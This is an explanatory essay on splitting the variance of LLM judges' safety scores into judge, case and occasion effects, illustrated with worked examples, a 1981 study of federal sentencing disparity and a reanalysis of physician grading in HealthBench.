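# Splitting the variation in LLM judges' safety scores into judge effects and case effects

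## How the variation in judgments is split into parts

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the output of another model. Safety evaluations use LLM judges because a test can produce far more responses than people can read. The evaluator sends a prompt to the model under test, then gives the judge the prompt, the response and a scoring rubric. One prompt and one response together make up a case. The evaluator records the judge's verdict on each case, which may be a label (safe or unsafe) or a number on a scale of harm. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve categories of hazard in this way, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

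If a judge gives a response 7 out of 10 for harm, the response may really be that bad. But the judge may also score everything high, be harsh on this topic in particular, or have returned a 6 on a second run. We can't tell these possibilities apart from a single score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three LLM judges score 141 AILuminate cases and split the variance of the average score by source. Differences between the judges' own averages accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and differences between judges that were specific to particular cases accounted for another 16.7 percent.

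### Noise and bias

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the study of human professionals. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical", such as two judges in one courthouse giving different sentences for the same crime. Their main tool is the noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same realistic cases to people who do interchangeable work and measures how much their answers vary. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit found a difference of about 55 percent. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the auditor does not need to know the correct answer, because if the judgments vary then so do the errors. The auditor does need a set of judgments, because noise cannot be identified in a single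 one.

Where a correct answer does exist, the framework starts from this identity:

error² = bias² + noise²

Here error² is the average squared distance between the judgments and the right answer, bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" and also extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as bias. Two more identities divide up the noise among a group of judges, or system noise:

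system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise is the variation in how severe the judges are on average. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after removing differences in average severity and differences between cases. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give an example with cancer doctors who outline tumours on scans. A doctor who always draws larger outlines than another adds to level noise, while doctors who react differently to particular kinds of tumour add to pattern noise. Part of pattern noise is stable and would reappear if the doctors outlined the same scan again. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing things like fatigue or time pressure. The terms are squared because the variances of unrelated parts add up, while their standard deviations don't.

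Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, object to the label “stable pattern noise”, which Kahneman and colleagues use for differences in how people consistently weigh the features of a case. Doherty and colleagues come from a research tradition that has long studied this consistent weighing and calls it judgment policy. They think the differences often reflect honest disagreement, which people should examine before they try to get rid of it.

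I think the objection also applies to LLM judges. If a rubric doesn't specify whether chemistry from a school textbook counts as harmful, two judges that disagree about it have exposed a gap in the rubric, which averaging their scores doesn't fill. The variation is calculated the same way under either name, but whether it is unwanted depends on what the score is for.

### The score model, with numbers

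The identities follow from a model that writes each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + case effect + judge effect + judge-by-case effect + occasion effect

The case effect, which is the signal, is how far a case's average score across all judges lies from the overall mean. The judge effect is how far a judge's average score across all cases lies from that mean, and the spread of judge effects is level noise. The judge-by-case effect, or stable pattern noise, is how much harsher or milder than usual a judge consistently is on one case. The occasion effect is whatever changes when the same judge scores the same case again.

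A fresh response from the tested model to the same prompt counts as a new case, so changes in that model's responses are not part of the occasion effect. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measured the two sources of variation separately, and re-running the tested models changed scores roughly 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as re-running the judges on fixed responses.

Suppose three judges each score four responses for harm from 0 to 10, in two passes. The table shows the average of the two passes. In every cell, one pass is 0.5 above that average and the other is 0.5 below.

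| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Case average | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. The case effects are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and their squares average 5. The judge effects are −1, 0 and 1, and their squares average 0.67.

The judge-by-case effect for each cell is the actual figure minus the one predicted from its case and judge. For Judge 1 on Case A, the prediction is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 and the actual figure is 2, so the effect is +1. Judge 1's effect on Case B is −1. Judge 3 has the opposite effects, −1 on Case A and +1 on Case B, and the other eight cells match their predictions exactly. The average squared effect over the twelve cells is therefore 4/12, or about 0.33. The occasion effects are all 0.5 in size, so their average square is 0.25.

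The four parts add up to 6.25, which is the average squared distance of the 24 scores from 5. System noise² is 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.25 = 1.25, so system noise is about 1.1 points on the scale. Case A contributes to pattern noise even though all the judges give it a 2, because Judge 1 should have scored it lower than Judge 3 did, given their usual severity.

If careful experts had settled the correct scores at 1, 3, 5 and 7, every case average would be one point too high. Bias would be 1, and error² would be 1 + 1.25 = 2.25. This bias can't be detected from the table, and Judge 1, who looks like the lenient outlier, would be the only judge with the right average. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their own version of the model in *CyclicJudge*, where a bias that every judge on the panel shares is hidden in the panel's mean.

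### Why one pass is not enough

If each judge had scored each case only once, and the scores were the twelve numbers in the table, the leftovers would again give 0.33, but there would be no way to tell from that single pass how much was stable pattern noise and how much was occasion noise. If a second pass returned the same twelve numbers, all of the 0.33 would be stable pattern noise. If instead Judge 1 scored the first two cases 0 and 4, Judge 3 scored them 4 and 4, and everything else stayed the same, the leftovers would cancel between the passes, and all of the 0.33 would be occasion noise.

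A 1981 study in which federal judges sentenced the same sixteen hypothetical offenders has this limit, as does any evaluation that calls each judge once per case. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of 350,000 judgments, ran every judgment three times for this reason. The repeats were useless at first because a caching service returned stored answers.

### From a sample to an estimate

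The averages of squares above describe 24 scores. As estimates of how judges and cases vary in general, they are inaccurate and mostly too low. The distances between a judge's two passes on a case and their midpoint come out too small, because the judge's long-run average for that case is probably not at the midpoint. Differences between judges can also look too large. Even if the judges were equally severe in the long run, their averages over four cases would differ a little, because pattern and occasion effects don't cancel completely over so few scores.

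The analysis of variance corrects for both. For each source, it sums the squared effects over all 24 scores and divides by the number of independent differences (for judges, one fewer than the number of judges). This gives mean squares of 40 for cases, 8 for judges, 1.33 for judge-by-case and 0.5 for occasions. Then it subtracts the leakage. The judge-by-case component is (1.33 − 0.5)/2, because each cell holds two scores. The judge component is (8 − 1.33)/8, and the case component is (40 − 1.33)/6.

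| Source | Average of squares | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 5 | 6.44 |
| Judge | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Judge-by-case | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Occasion | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, derives the version for one score per cell, where the judge-by-case and occasion rows merge into one. The subtraction can produce a negative variance when a true component is small. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, list negative estimates among the method's problems, along with sampling error. Sampling error is severe here because, with three judges, the figure of 0.83 is based on two independent differences between judges.

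### The precision of an average score

A safety report usually gives an average over many cases. If every judge scores every case (a crossed design), with n cases, k judges and r repeats, the variance of that average is

case/n + judge/k + judge-by-case/(nk) + occasion/(nkr)

where each word stands for the corrected variance component. Each denominator counts how many separate draws of that effect go into the average. A new case brings a new case effect and new judge-by-case effects, but it does not bring a new judge. So the judge term has no n in it, and more cases never shrink it. If a bathroom scale reads a kilogram heavy, weighing a thousand people on it does not help.

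Putting the estimates from the example into the formula gives the following.

| Cases | Judges | Repeats | Total scores | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 33 | 3 | 1 | 99 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Having one judge score ten times as many cases barely helps. With a hundred calls, it is much better to have three judges score the same third of the cases than to have one judge score them all.

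The usual error bar leaves out the variation between judges. Dividing the standard deviation of one judge's 1,000 scores by √1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.09, a tenth of the figure in the table. In simulations, Messing found that intervals calculated this way miss the true value more often as the number of cases grows, because they narrow around a value that depends on the judge. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small.

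However, if one judge scores two models on the same cases, the judge's general severity cancels out of the difference between them. The judge's tendency to favour one of the models does not cancel, and Anand shows that this term also does not depend on n. Anand measures precision by the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. With one judge, adding cases cannot raise that share above a certain ceiling. For questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat tasks, the ceiling was 0.60 over a panel of nine judges and 0.798 over the six current ones, against a conventional target of 0.8.

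The ceiling depended heavily on the scoring format. It rose to 0.986 when the judges chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one alone. But in that format, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

### Random and fixed judges

The term judge/k makes sense only if the judges represent a larger group of possible judges. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory*, part of a manual for language testers, calls the conditions of a measurement random if they are treated as a sample from a much larger collection, the universe, and fixed if they are the only conditions of interest. If the judges are fixed and all of them score every case, the judge term drops out, and the average describes only how this panel would score.

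Zhu and colleagues work out the intermediate case, in which an evaluator draws k judges from a fixed panel of K. The judge term becomes (judge/k) × (K − k)/(K − 1), where judge is now the variance within that panel. With a panel of five, the term equals the full judge variance when one judge is drawn, a sixth of it when three are drawn, and zero when all five are drawn.

Messing treats judges as fixed because people choose judge models deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of them, but Messing's formula for the error bar still includes a judge term to allow for new judges. When the target is one fixed panel, the resulting 95 percent intervals are too wide and cover the true value 99 to 100 percent of the time. The right treatment depends on the claim being made, so it can't be determined from the data. Treating judges as fixed is enough for the claim "This panel gives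 the model 4.8". The claim "The model is safe" should still hold with a different competent judge, so its error bar has to include the judge term.

These distinctions come from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests. Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on it in 1963. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers date the theory from a 1972 monograph, which grew mainly out of work in the 1960s.

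*Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) distinguishes a generalizability study, which estimates the variance components, from a decision study. The decision study uses those components to predict how precise a planned measurement would be, as in the table of designs above. A larger design with human raters requires finding and paying more people, whereas one with LLM judges requires only more calls to a model. Messing projected the standard error of 360 designs for AILuminate. Scoring 141 cases with three judges and three wordings of the judge's prompt, instead of one of each, cut the projected standard error by 49 percent and took nine times as many calls. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 percent and took 120 times as many calls as the design with one judge and one wording.

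### Yes/no verdicts

Many safety judges return only a label, safe or unsafe. If unsafe is coded as 1 and safe as 0, the variance of the score is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a 1. Two independent scores can differ in two ways (1 then 0, or 0 then 1), so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. A judge that flags a response in 20 percent of runs has an occasion variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on that case, and two of its runs disagree 32 percent of the time.

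This means that variance components can be calculated from disagreement rates. Occasion noise² is half the rate at which pairs of runs by the same judge on the same case disagree, averaged over judges and cases. System noise² is half the disagreement rate for pairs of different judges on the same case. If different judges disagree in 14 percent of pairs and runs by the same judge disagree in 4 percent, system noise² is 0.07 and occasion noise² is 0.02, which leaves 0.05 for level and stable pattern noise together. The rule holds only for pairs. The share of cases on which a verdict changed at least once in ten runs is larger, and halving it does not give occasion noise².

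The variance of yes/no verdicts also depends on how common each label is. In Messing's AILuminate data, 94 percent of verdicts were "safe", so the total variance is about 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056, and the noise can't exceed that. The same judges would probably look noisier on a test with more borderline responses.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The occasion term assumes that repeats are independent draws. LLM judges that start afresh on each call seem to fit this assumption better than people, who remember cases they have seen. But if a judge returns the same score every time, its repeats show no variation to measure. The statistical model also uses one occasion variance for all judges. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports a test of this on machine translations, with three open-weight judges and five repeats each. The standard deviations from run to run were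 0.072, 0.121 and 0.346, so a pooled figure would describe none of the three judges well.

Treating judges as random assumes they were drawn from a population, and the population of LLM judges is hard to define. Anand's panel of nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a second copy of one model reached through another provider. Leaving those three out raised the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.60 to 0.798. Judges from the same model family are also not independent, so five of them provide less information than five independent draws. In a separate panel of five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale.

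Finally, a judge has to stay the same from one pass to the next. *MAWILE* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing LLM judges, defines a judge by its model and decoding settings, its prompt, its rubric, the code that processes its raw output, and the verdicts it may return. By this definition, a provider that updates the model without changing its name has changed the judge. The new judge may have its own severity and pattern, but the score model has no term for a change of judge, so an evaluator who compares runs from before and after the update will count the difference as occasion noise.

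## Federal judges sentencing the same sixteen offenders

In the early 1970s, a US federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, argued that a defendant's prison term therefore depended heavily on which judge heard the case. His evidence was mostly anecdotal, and researchers soon tried to measure the problem. In a 1974 study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, fifty judges read the same reports on defendants, and their sentences for one heroin dealer ranged from one to ten years.

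A range like that shows that judges disagree, but not whether some are consistently harsher or whether they react differently to particular crimes. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) tried to separate these explanations using the first national survey of federal judges on the subject. Congress was considering a commission to write sentencing guidelines, and the researchers wanted to give it facts to start from.

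### The sixteen cases

In the autumn of 1979, interviewers met with 264 federal district judges for an average of ninety minutes each. Each judge read sixteen short written cases and sentenced each offender to any combination of prison, supervised time and a fine. The interviewers asked for the time the offender should actually serve. The analysis of prison terms covers 3,328 sentences from 208 of the judges, averaging 84 months.

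Each case consisted of seven facts, and each fact had two possible values:

- the crime was bank robbery or fraud
- the offender was 18 to 24 years old, or 35 to 64
- the offender had no record, or twelve arrests and four convictions
- the offender was an accomplice or the principal
- the conviction followed a guilty plea or a trial
- the sum was under $1,000 or over $100,000
- the robber did or didn't use a weapon, or the fraudster did or didn't belong to a criminal organisation.

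Seven facts with two values each allow 128 combinations. The researchers chose sixteen so that each value appears in eight cases, and each pair of values from two different facts appears together in four. The eight robberies therefore have the same mix of ages, records and roles as the eight frauds.

### The split

Clancy and colleagues attribute 45 percent of the variation in prison terms to the cases and 21 percent to the judges' average severity. The remaining 34 percent is attributed to neither. These are shares of the raw sums of squares, so they need the same correction for leakage as the worked example in the previous section. The published sums are enough to calculate that correction. Sixteen cases give 15 degrees of freedom (independent differences), 208 judges give 207, and the remainder has 15 × 207 = 3,105.

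| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 49,735 | 15 | 3,316 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| Judge | 23,916 | 207 | 115.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Leftover | 37,985 | 3,105 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 3.5 |

The judge component is (115.5 − 12.2)/16, or about 6.5, because each judge's average covers sixteen cases. The case component is (3,316 − 12.2)/208. Level noise is the square root of the judge component, about 2.5 years, and pattern noise is the square root of 12.2, about 3.5 years. System noise combines the two and is √(6.5 + 12.2), or 4.3 years, on an average sentence of seven years.

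The leftover 34 percent is all disagreement among the judges. Clancy and colleagues attribute part of it to judges reacting differently to the facts and part to facts that matter more in combination. But their mean square for cases already uses all 15 degrees of freedom that sixteen cases provide, so the case row includes any effect of a combination that the judges share.

The split is very different for the other parts of the sentence. The cases explain only 1 percent of the variation in supervised time and 4 percent of the variation in fines, while the judges' averages explain 55 and 38 percent. The judges' noise level therefore depends on which part of the sentence they are setting, even on the same cases in one sitting.

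Clancy and colleagues also combined prison, supervision and fines into one severity score, and the judges' share of the variation rose to 65 percent. That figure is hard to interpret because they built the score from each judge's own ratings of how severe various sentences are. Some of the 65 percent is therefore disagreement about how severe a sentence is, since two judges who impose identical sentences can get different scores if one considers prison more severe than the other does.

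### The figures in *Noise*

Kahneman and colleagues use this study to explain level and pattern noise, but their figures don't match the published sums.

| | *Noise* (years) | From the published sums (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Pattern noise | about 2.4 | 3.5 |
| System noise | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Level noise is close. System noise is not, and the gap is too large for rounding.

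One possible explanation is how the figure was averaged. Kahneman and colleagues give 3.4 years as the standard deviation "for the average case". They may have taken the standard deviation of the 208 sentences for each case and then averaged the sixteen results. That would give a lower figure than averaging the variances and then taking the square root, since sentences presumably vary much more for grave crimes than for minor ones. But the identity that splits system noise into level and pattern noise holds for averaged variances, so it requires the higher figure. Another possibility is that 3.4 is the leftover part alone, because the square root of 37,985/3,328 is 3.38. The published sums aren't enough to tell which of these happened, if either did.

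The difference changes the conclusion. In *Noise*, level and pattern noise contribute about equally to the disagreement. In the published sums, the squared pattern noise is nearly twice the squared level noise, so it matters more how a judge reacts to the particular case than how harsh the judge is overall. The expected gap between two randomly chosen judges on the same case also grows, from the book's 3.8 years to about 4.9. (Both gaps assume that sentences follow a normal curve, which is only roughly true of a quantity that can't go below zero.)

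### What one interview can't show

Clancy and colleagues distinguish disagreement between judges from instability within a judge, where the same judge would sentence the same case differently at another time. They measured only disagreement between judges, and infer that their results probably understate the real disparity.

That inference seems wrong, because a judge who wavered between four and six years for an offender had to name one figure in the interview, and that figure already reflects the wavering. Two judges' answers differ partly because both of them waver. So the 4.3 years of system noise already include instability, although, as in the worked example, we can't tell from a single pass how much of the leftover 12.2 it accounts for. Kahneman and colleagues treat the leftover as lasting because they think experienced judges surely have settled ideas about offences and offenders,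 but they concede that it must include some occasion noise.

The judge row has a similar but less obvious problem. A judge who was in a bad mood on the day of the interview may have been harsher in all sixteen cases. The analysis would count that harshness as level noise, even though the mood might have passed by the next morning.

There is some evidence that the differences between judges' average sentences weren't mainly due to mood. For 116 of the judges, Clancy and colleagues tried to predict the average prison term from the judges' backgrounds and opinions, which had no direct bearing on the cases. Southern judges gave longer sentences, as did conservatives and those who cared most about keeping offenders off the streets. Together, the predictors accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the averages. This figure is probably too high, since they used stepwise regression, which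 picks the predictors that happen to fit best. Most of the predictors were also opinions given in the same interview as the sentences, so mood could have affected both. But region was also a significant predictor, and it doesn't change with a judge's mood.

### Finding stable patterns without repeats

The obvious way to separate judges' lasting patterns from wavering is to have them sentence the same case again. This is awkward with people because, as Kahneman and colleagues point out, a judge who recognises a case will probably repeat the earlier answer. The balanced design offers a way round this because every judge saw eight robberies and eight frauds, though none saw the same case twice.

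A judge's robbery premium is that judge's average sentence for the robberies minus the same judge's average for the frauds. The premium averages 5.5 years across all the judges. Even if the leftovers were only wavering, the premiums would differ somewhat from judge to judge, because ups and downs don't cancel completely over eight cases. The question is whether they differ by more than that.

Clancy and colleagues published the share of the variance that comes from judges reacting differently to each of six facts.

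| Judges' differing reactions to | Prison (%) | Supervised time (%) | Fine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of crime | 11.7 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| Criminal record | 4.8 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Sum of money | 2.3 | 2.6 | 36.0 |
| Age | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Role | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Plea or trial | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 22.8 | 24.9 | 46.3 |
| Chance level for each fact | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's figures. For prison terms, the six facts account for 22.8 of the 34.0 points of leftover variance, leaving 11.2. Each fact uses 207 of the 3,105 degrees of freedom, so the six together leave 1,863, or nine times 207. If the remaining 11.2 points are all wavering, then wavering also contributes 11.2/9 points, a little over 1.2, to each fact's figure.

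The weight given to type of crime varies across judges by more than nine times the variance expected from inconsistency within individual judges alone (the chance level). For criminal record, the variance is almost four times the chance level. The extra sentence for robbery has a standard deviation of about 4.0 years across judges, compared with about 1.3 years from inconsistency alone. The variance for age and role barely exceeds the chance level, and the variance for plea or trial is below it.

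Chance accounts for about 7.5 of the 22.8 points, which leaves about 15 points of stable pattern noise. That is a minimum, because the remaining 11.2 points may include stable reactions to the seventh fact or to combinations of facts. In years, stable pattern noise is at least 2.3 and occasion noise at most 2.6. The factorial cases don't fully separate the two, but they show that the judges weren't simply erratic.

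The main limitation of this result is that "stable" means consistent over sixteen cases in one sitting. A judge who had read about a violent robbery that morning might have been hard on all eight robbers and felt differently a week later. Clancy and colleagues checked reliability by asking judges, later in the same interview, to rate how much each fact should affect a sentence. Those ratings correlated strongly with the sentences, in some cases above 0.9, but a judge who has just given robbers long sentences may want to sound consistent.

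The labels in the table are also less certain than the total. With sixteen cases instead of 128, some comparisons coincide. The eight offenders without a record are exactly those who either took a small sum and had a weapon or a criminal organisation behind them, or took a large sum and had neither. A judge who felt strongly about that combination would look like one who felt strongly about criminal records, though the pattern would be stable in either case.

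Some of the pattern noise comes from differences in severity. Suppose a harsh judge gives every offender a sentence 36 percent longer than average, which is about one standard deviation of the judges' averages. This judge adds many more years to a long sentence than to a short one. Because the analysis treats harshness as a fixed number of added years, it counts the difference as pattern noise. Proportional harshness of this kind would give the robbery premium a standard deviation of about 2.0 years, enough to account for a bit over a quarter of its real variance. The rest seems to reflect judges' different views of how serious white-collar crime is compared with ordinary crime, as Clancy and colleagues suggest.

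Judges were also asked the purpose of some of their sentences, and for twelve of the sixteen offenders no majority chose the same one. Judges who wanted to keep the offender out of society tended to give the longest terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation the shortest. They named the purpose only after setting the sentence, so it may have been a justification rather than a cause. Still, much of this "noise" seems to be disagreement about what prison is for, a question the law at the time left to each judge.

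Doherty and colleagues describe judgment analysis, an older version of the same method, which uses regression to predict one person's judgments from the features of the cases. Much of the predictable variance in a judge's sentences is the case effect, which other judges share (nearly all of them punish robbery more than fraud). Only differences between the judges' formulas are noise, so Doherty and colleagues are wrong to equate all the predictable variance with stable pattern noise. They also equate the unpredictable variance with occasion noise, but it includes any consistent reaction that the regression has no term for. Like the 2.6 years above, it is therefore an upper limit on occasion noise.

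Other studies provide evidence for the approach that the sentencing study lacks. In a 1976 study that Doherty and colleagues summarise, sixteen insurance managers evaluated job applicants described by 66 features. The researchers fitted a formula to each manager's judgments of some applicants and tested it on others. The correlations between predicted and actual judgments ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, so the managers had real policies but applied them loosely. In another study, forty accounting students rated 160 imaginary job offers. Eleven returned for a second session, and seven of them picked out their own formula when shown those of all forty students. This at least suggests the formulas captured something that lasted beyond the first session.

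Evaluators can build test cases for LLM judges on the same plan, which is useful for judges whose repeated scores never vary.

### From written cases to real stakes

The offenders were hypothetical, and the judges had only seven facts about each. Clancy and colleagues accept that a real judge would have more, and that some of the disagreement might disappear with more information. But they cite earlier research suggesting that sentencing and parole decisions depend on only about five factors. Kahneman and colleagues expect judges to disagree more in real courtrooms, because more information gives them more to disagree about.

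Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist, worries instead that busy judges may not take such exercises seriously. If they don't, researchers will mistake inattention for inconsistency. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, Uhl and Justin Pickett (2025) avoided this problem by using Poland's judicial exam, where several hundred candidates spend six hours on the same detailed case file and their careers depend on the result. For one offender, 54 percent of the candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years.

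Inattention probably doesn't explain that. But each exam has only one offender, so the data fill a single column of the judge-by-case table. With one column, we can't tell whether a candidate who chose prison is harsh in general or reacted to something in this file.

### Court records

In court records, by contrast, each judge decides hundreds of real cases, but each case has only one judge. Comparing similar cases through regression doesn't really solve this. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) note in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that legally relevant factors explain as much as 70 percent of the variation in federal prison terms. The rest may be noise, or it may reflect facts that the judge knew but that weren't in the database.

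Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over enough cases, two judges in the same courthouse should get about the same mix of offenders, so if their average sentences differ by more than chance allows, the judges account for the difference. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) used random assignment to study the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The Guidelines placed each offender in one of 258 boxes according to the offence and the criminal record. Each box had a sentencing range, with the top 25 percent above the bottom. In the years studied, judges could depart from the range only in limited circumstances.

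Anderson and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each judge a personal effect on sentence length and accounts separately for the many cases that end without prison. From the spread of these effects, they estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges in average sentence length was 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap fell by about a third as a percentage but only a fifth in months because sentences became longer over the period.

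These gaps are far smaller than in the survey, where level noise of 2.5 years implies an expected gap of about 41 percent between two judges' averages. Several things probably contribute. Anderson and colleagues compare judges within one courthouse, which removes regional differences, while the survey covered the whole country. The survey's cases were also extreme by design. In real cases, prosecutors choose the charges and often negotiate a plea before the judge decides the sentence.

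More importantly, the two methods measure different things. Anderson and colleagues define disparity as the variation that would result if every possible set of decision makers handled the same offender, which is system noise, but they can estimate only level noise from averages. Suppose one judge gives robbers ten years and fraudsters four, while a colleague gives everyone seven. If each judge's cases are half robberies and half frauds, both average seven years, and comparing their averages would show no disparity. Yet every defendant's sentence would differ by three years depending on which judge heard the case.

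Longer records don't make pattern effects visible in a judge's average, because the effects are positive for some cases and negative for others, and they cancel more completely as more cases are averaged. Hofer and colleagues, who used the same natural experiment and also found that the Guidelines had reduced disparity, call differences in averages the "tip of the iceberg". In the survey, level noise made up 6.5 of the 18.7 units of system variance, so a study of averages would have missed about two-thirds of that variance.

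Researchers can recover a little more by comparing judges' averages separately for each type of crime, which would show how the two judges in the example differ. Hofer and colleagues found that the improvement varied by type of case, and some types showed none. But finer divisions leave fewer cases per judge in each category, and no division will reveal a judge's reaction to something missing from the records.

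For yes/no decisions, judges' averages can at least set limits on how often they disagree. The legal scholar Joshua Fischman has worked on such bounds for inconsistency in court decisions. Suppose two judges receive comparable cases, and one grants 30 percent of applications while the other grants 50 percent. If the more lenient judge would grant every application the stricter one would, they would disagree on 20 percent of cases. If they would grant none of the same applications, they would disagree on 80 percent. Any rate in between is also possible.

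The limits are narrower for some pairs of judges than for others. Kahneman and colleagues cite two asylum judges in one Miami courthouse who granted 5 percent and 88 percent of applications. If their applicants were comparable, the two would disagree on between 83 and 93 percent of cases, so their average grant rates nearly determine how often they disagree. Two judges who each grant half of applications could disagree on anywhere from none to all of the cases, so their averages don't narrow the range at all.

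An evaluator who knows only how often two LLM judges flag responses overall also can't tell how often they disagree on individual responses. Two safety judges that each flag 10 percent of responses may agree on every response or disagree on as many as a fifth of them. But the evaluator can run both judges on the same responses and count the disagreements, while a court can't have two judges each sentence the same real defendant.

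## Physicians grading chatbots' health answers

Any number of physicians can grade the same chatbot response. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests language models on conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good response, and an LLM judge decides whether each response meets them. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians make the same yes/no decisions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used the physicians' grades for what they call a noise audit.

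A case here is one criterion applied to one response. The data contain 60,896 grades from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and 94 percent of the cases have exactly two graders. In 77 percent of the grades, the physician decided that the criterion was met. Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5 percent of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas modeled each grade (1 for met, 0 for not met) as the sum of an overall mean, a physician effect, a criterion effect and a residual.

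| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The variance in the physician row is level noise. Its square root is 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average passes about seven more cases in a hundred. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, which would mean that more than four-fifths of the variation is noise.

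### The missing case term

The residual isn't only noise, because the model has no term for the case. It has a term for the criterion, but only 34 criteria cover the 29,511 cases, so that term can't capture differences between responses graded on the same criterion. Suppose two chatbots answer a man with crushing chest pain, and one tells him to call an ambulance while the other suggests he rest. Every physician passes the first response and fails the second. These grades contain no noise, but the criterion and the physicians are the same for both responses, so the model puts the whole difference in the residual.

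Pairs of physicians disagree 22 percent of the time, which gives a quick check on whether the residual is all noise. For yes/no grades, the disagreement rate is twice system noise². If the residual were all noise, system noise² would be 0.0043 + 0.1477 = 0.152, and two physicians would disagree about 30 percent of the time.

The real rate of 0.220 implies a system noise² of 0.220/2 = 0.110. Subtracting the 0.0043 of level noise leaves about 0.106 for pattern and occasion noise together. The other 0.042 in the residual comes from real differences between cases that share a criterion. Since the criterion is part of the case, its 0.0286 also counts as a case effect.

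| Part | Borgohain and Mariathas's reading | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Case effects | 15.8% | 39.1% |
| Level noise | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | 81.8% | 58.5% |

So pattern and occasion noise make up nearly three-fifths of the variance. (The 0.220 comes from a fitted model of disagreement. Using the raw 22.5 percent instead gives 60 percent.)

Borgohain and Mariathas don't mention this problem among their limitations. They say that most cases have only two graders, that no physician graded the same case twice, and that a fully crossed model would have been better but was hard to compute at this scale. But two grades per case are enough to separate real differences between cases from disagreement between physicians, and the calculation above doesn't require fitting a model.

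The correction changes how many physicians an evaluator needs to grade each case. That number depends on the case share, 0.39, which is also roughly the correlation to expect between two physicians' grades. A common standard for good reliability is that cases account for 75 percent of the variance in average grades. Meeting it takes five physicians per case, but would take sixteen on Borgohain and Mariathas's reading.

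Borgohain and Mariathas's 2.4 percent measures how much clinicians differ in leniency, but they compare it with an intraclass correlation of 0.43 from another study, which measures how well clinicians agree. They suggest that the yes/no format may explain the gap between the two figures. The figure comparable to 0.43 is 0.39, which leaves hardly any gap.

One part of their conclusion clearly holds here. Level noise is only about 4 percent of system noise², compared with 35 percent among the federal judges. A yes/no question about one written criterion probably leaves much less room for differences in general severity than a free choice of prison term does.

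### Lasting patterns or passing inconsistency

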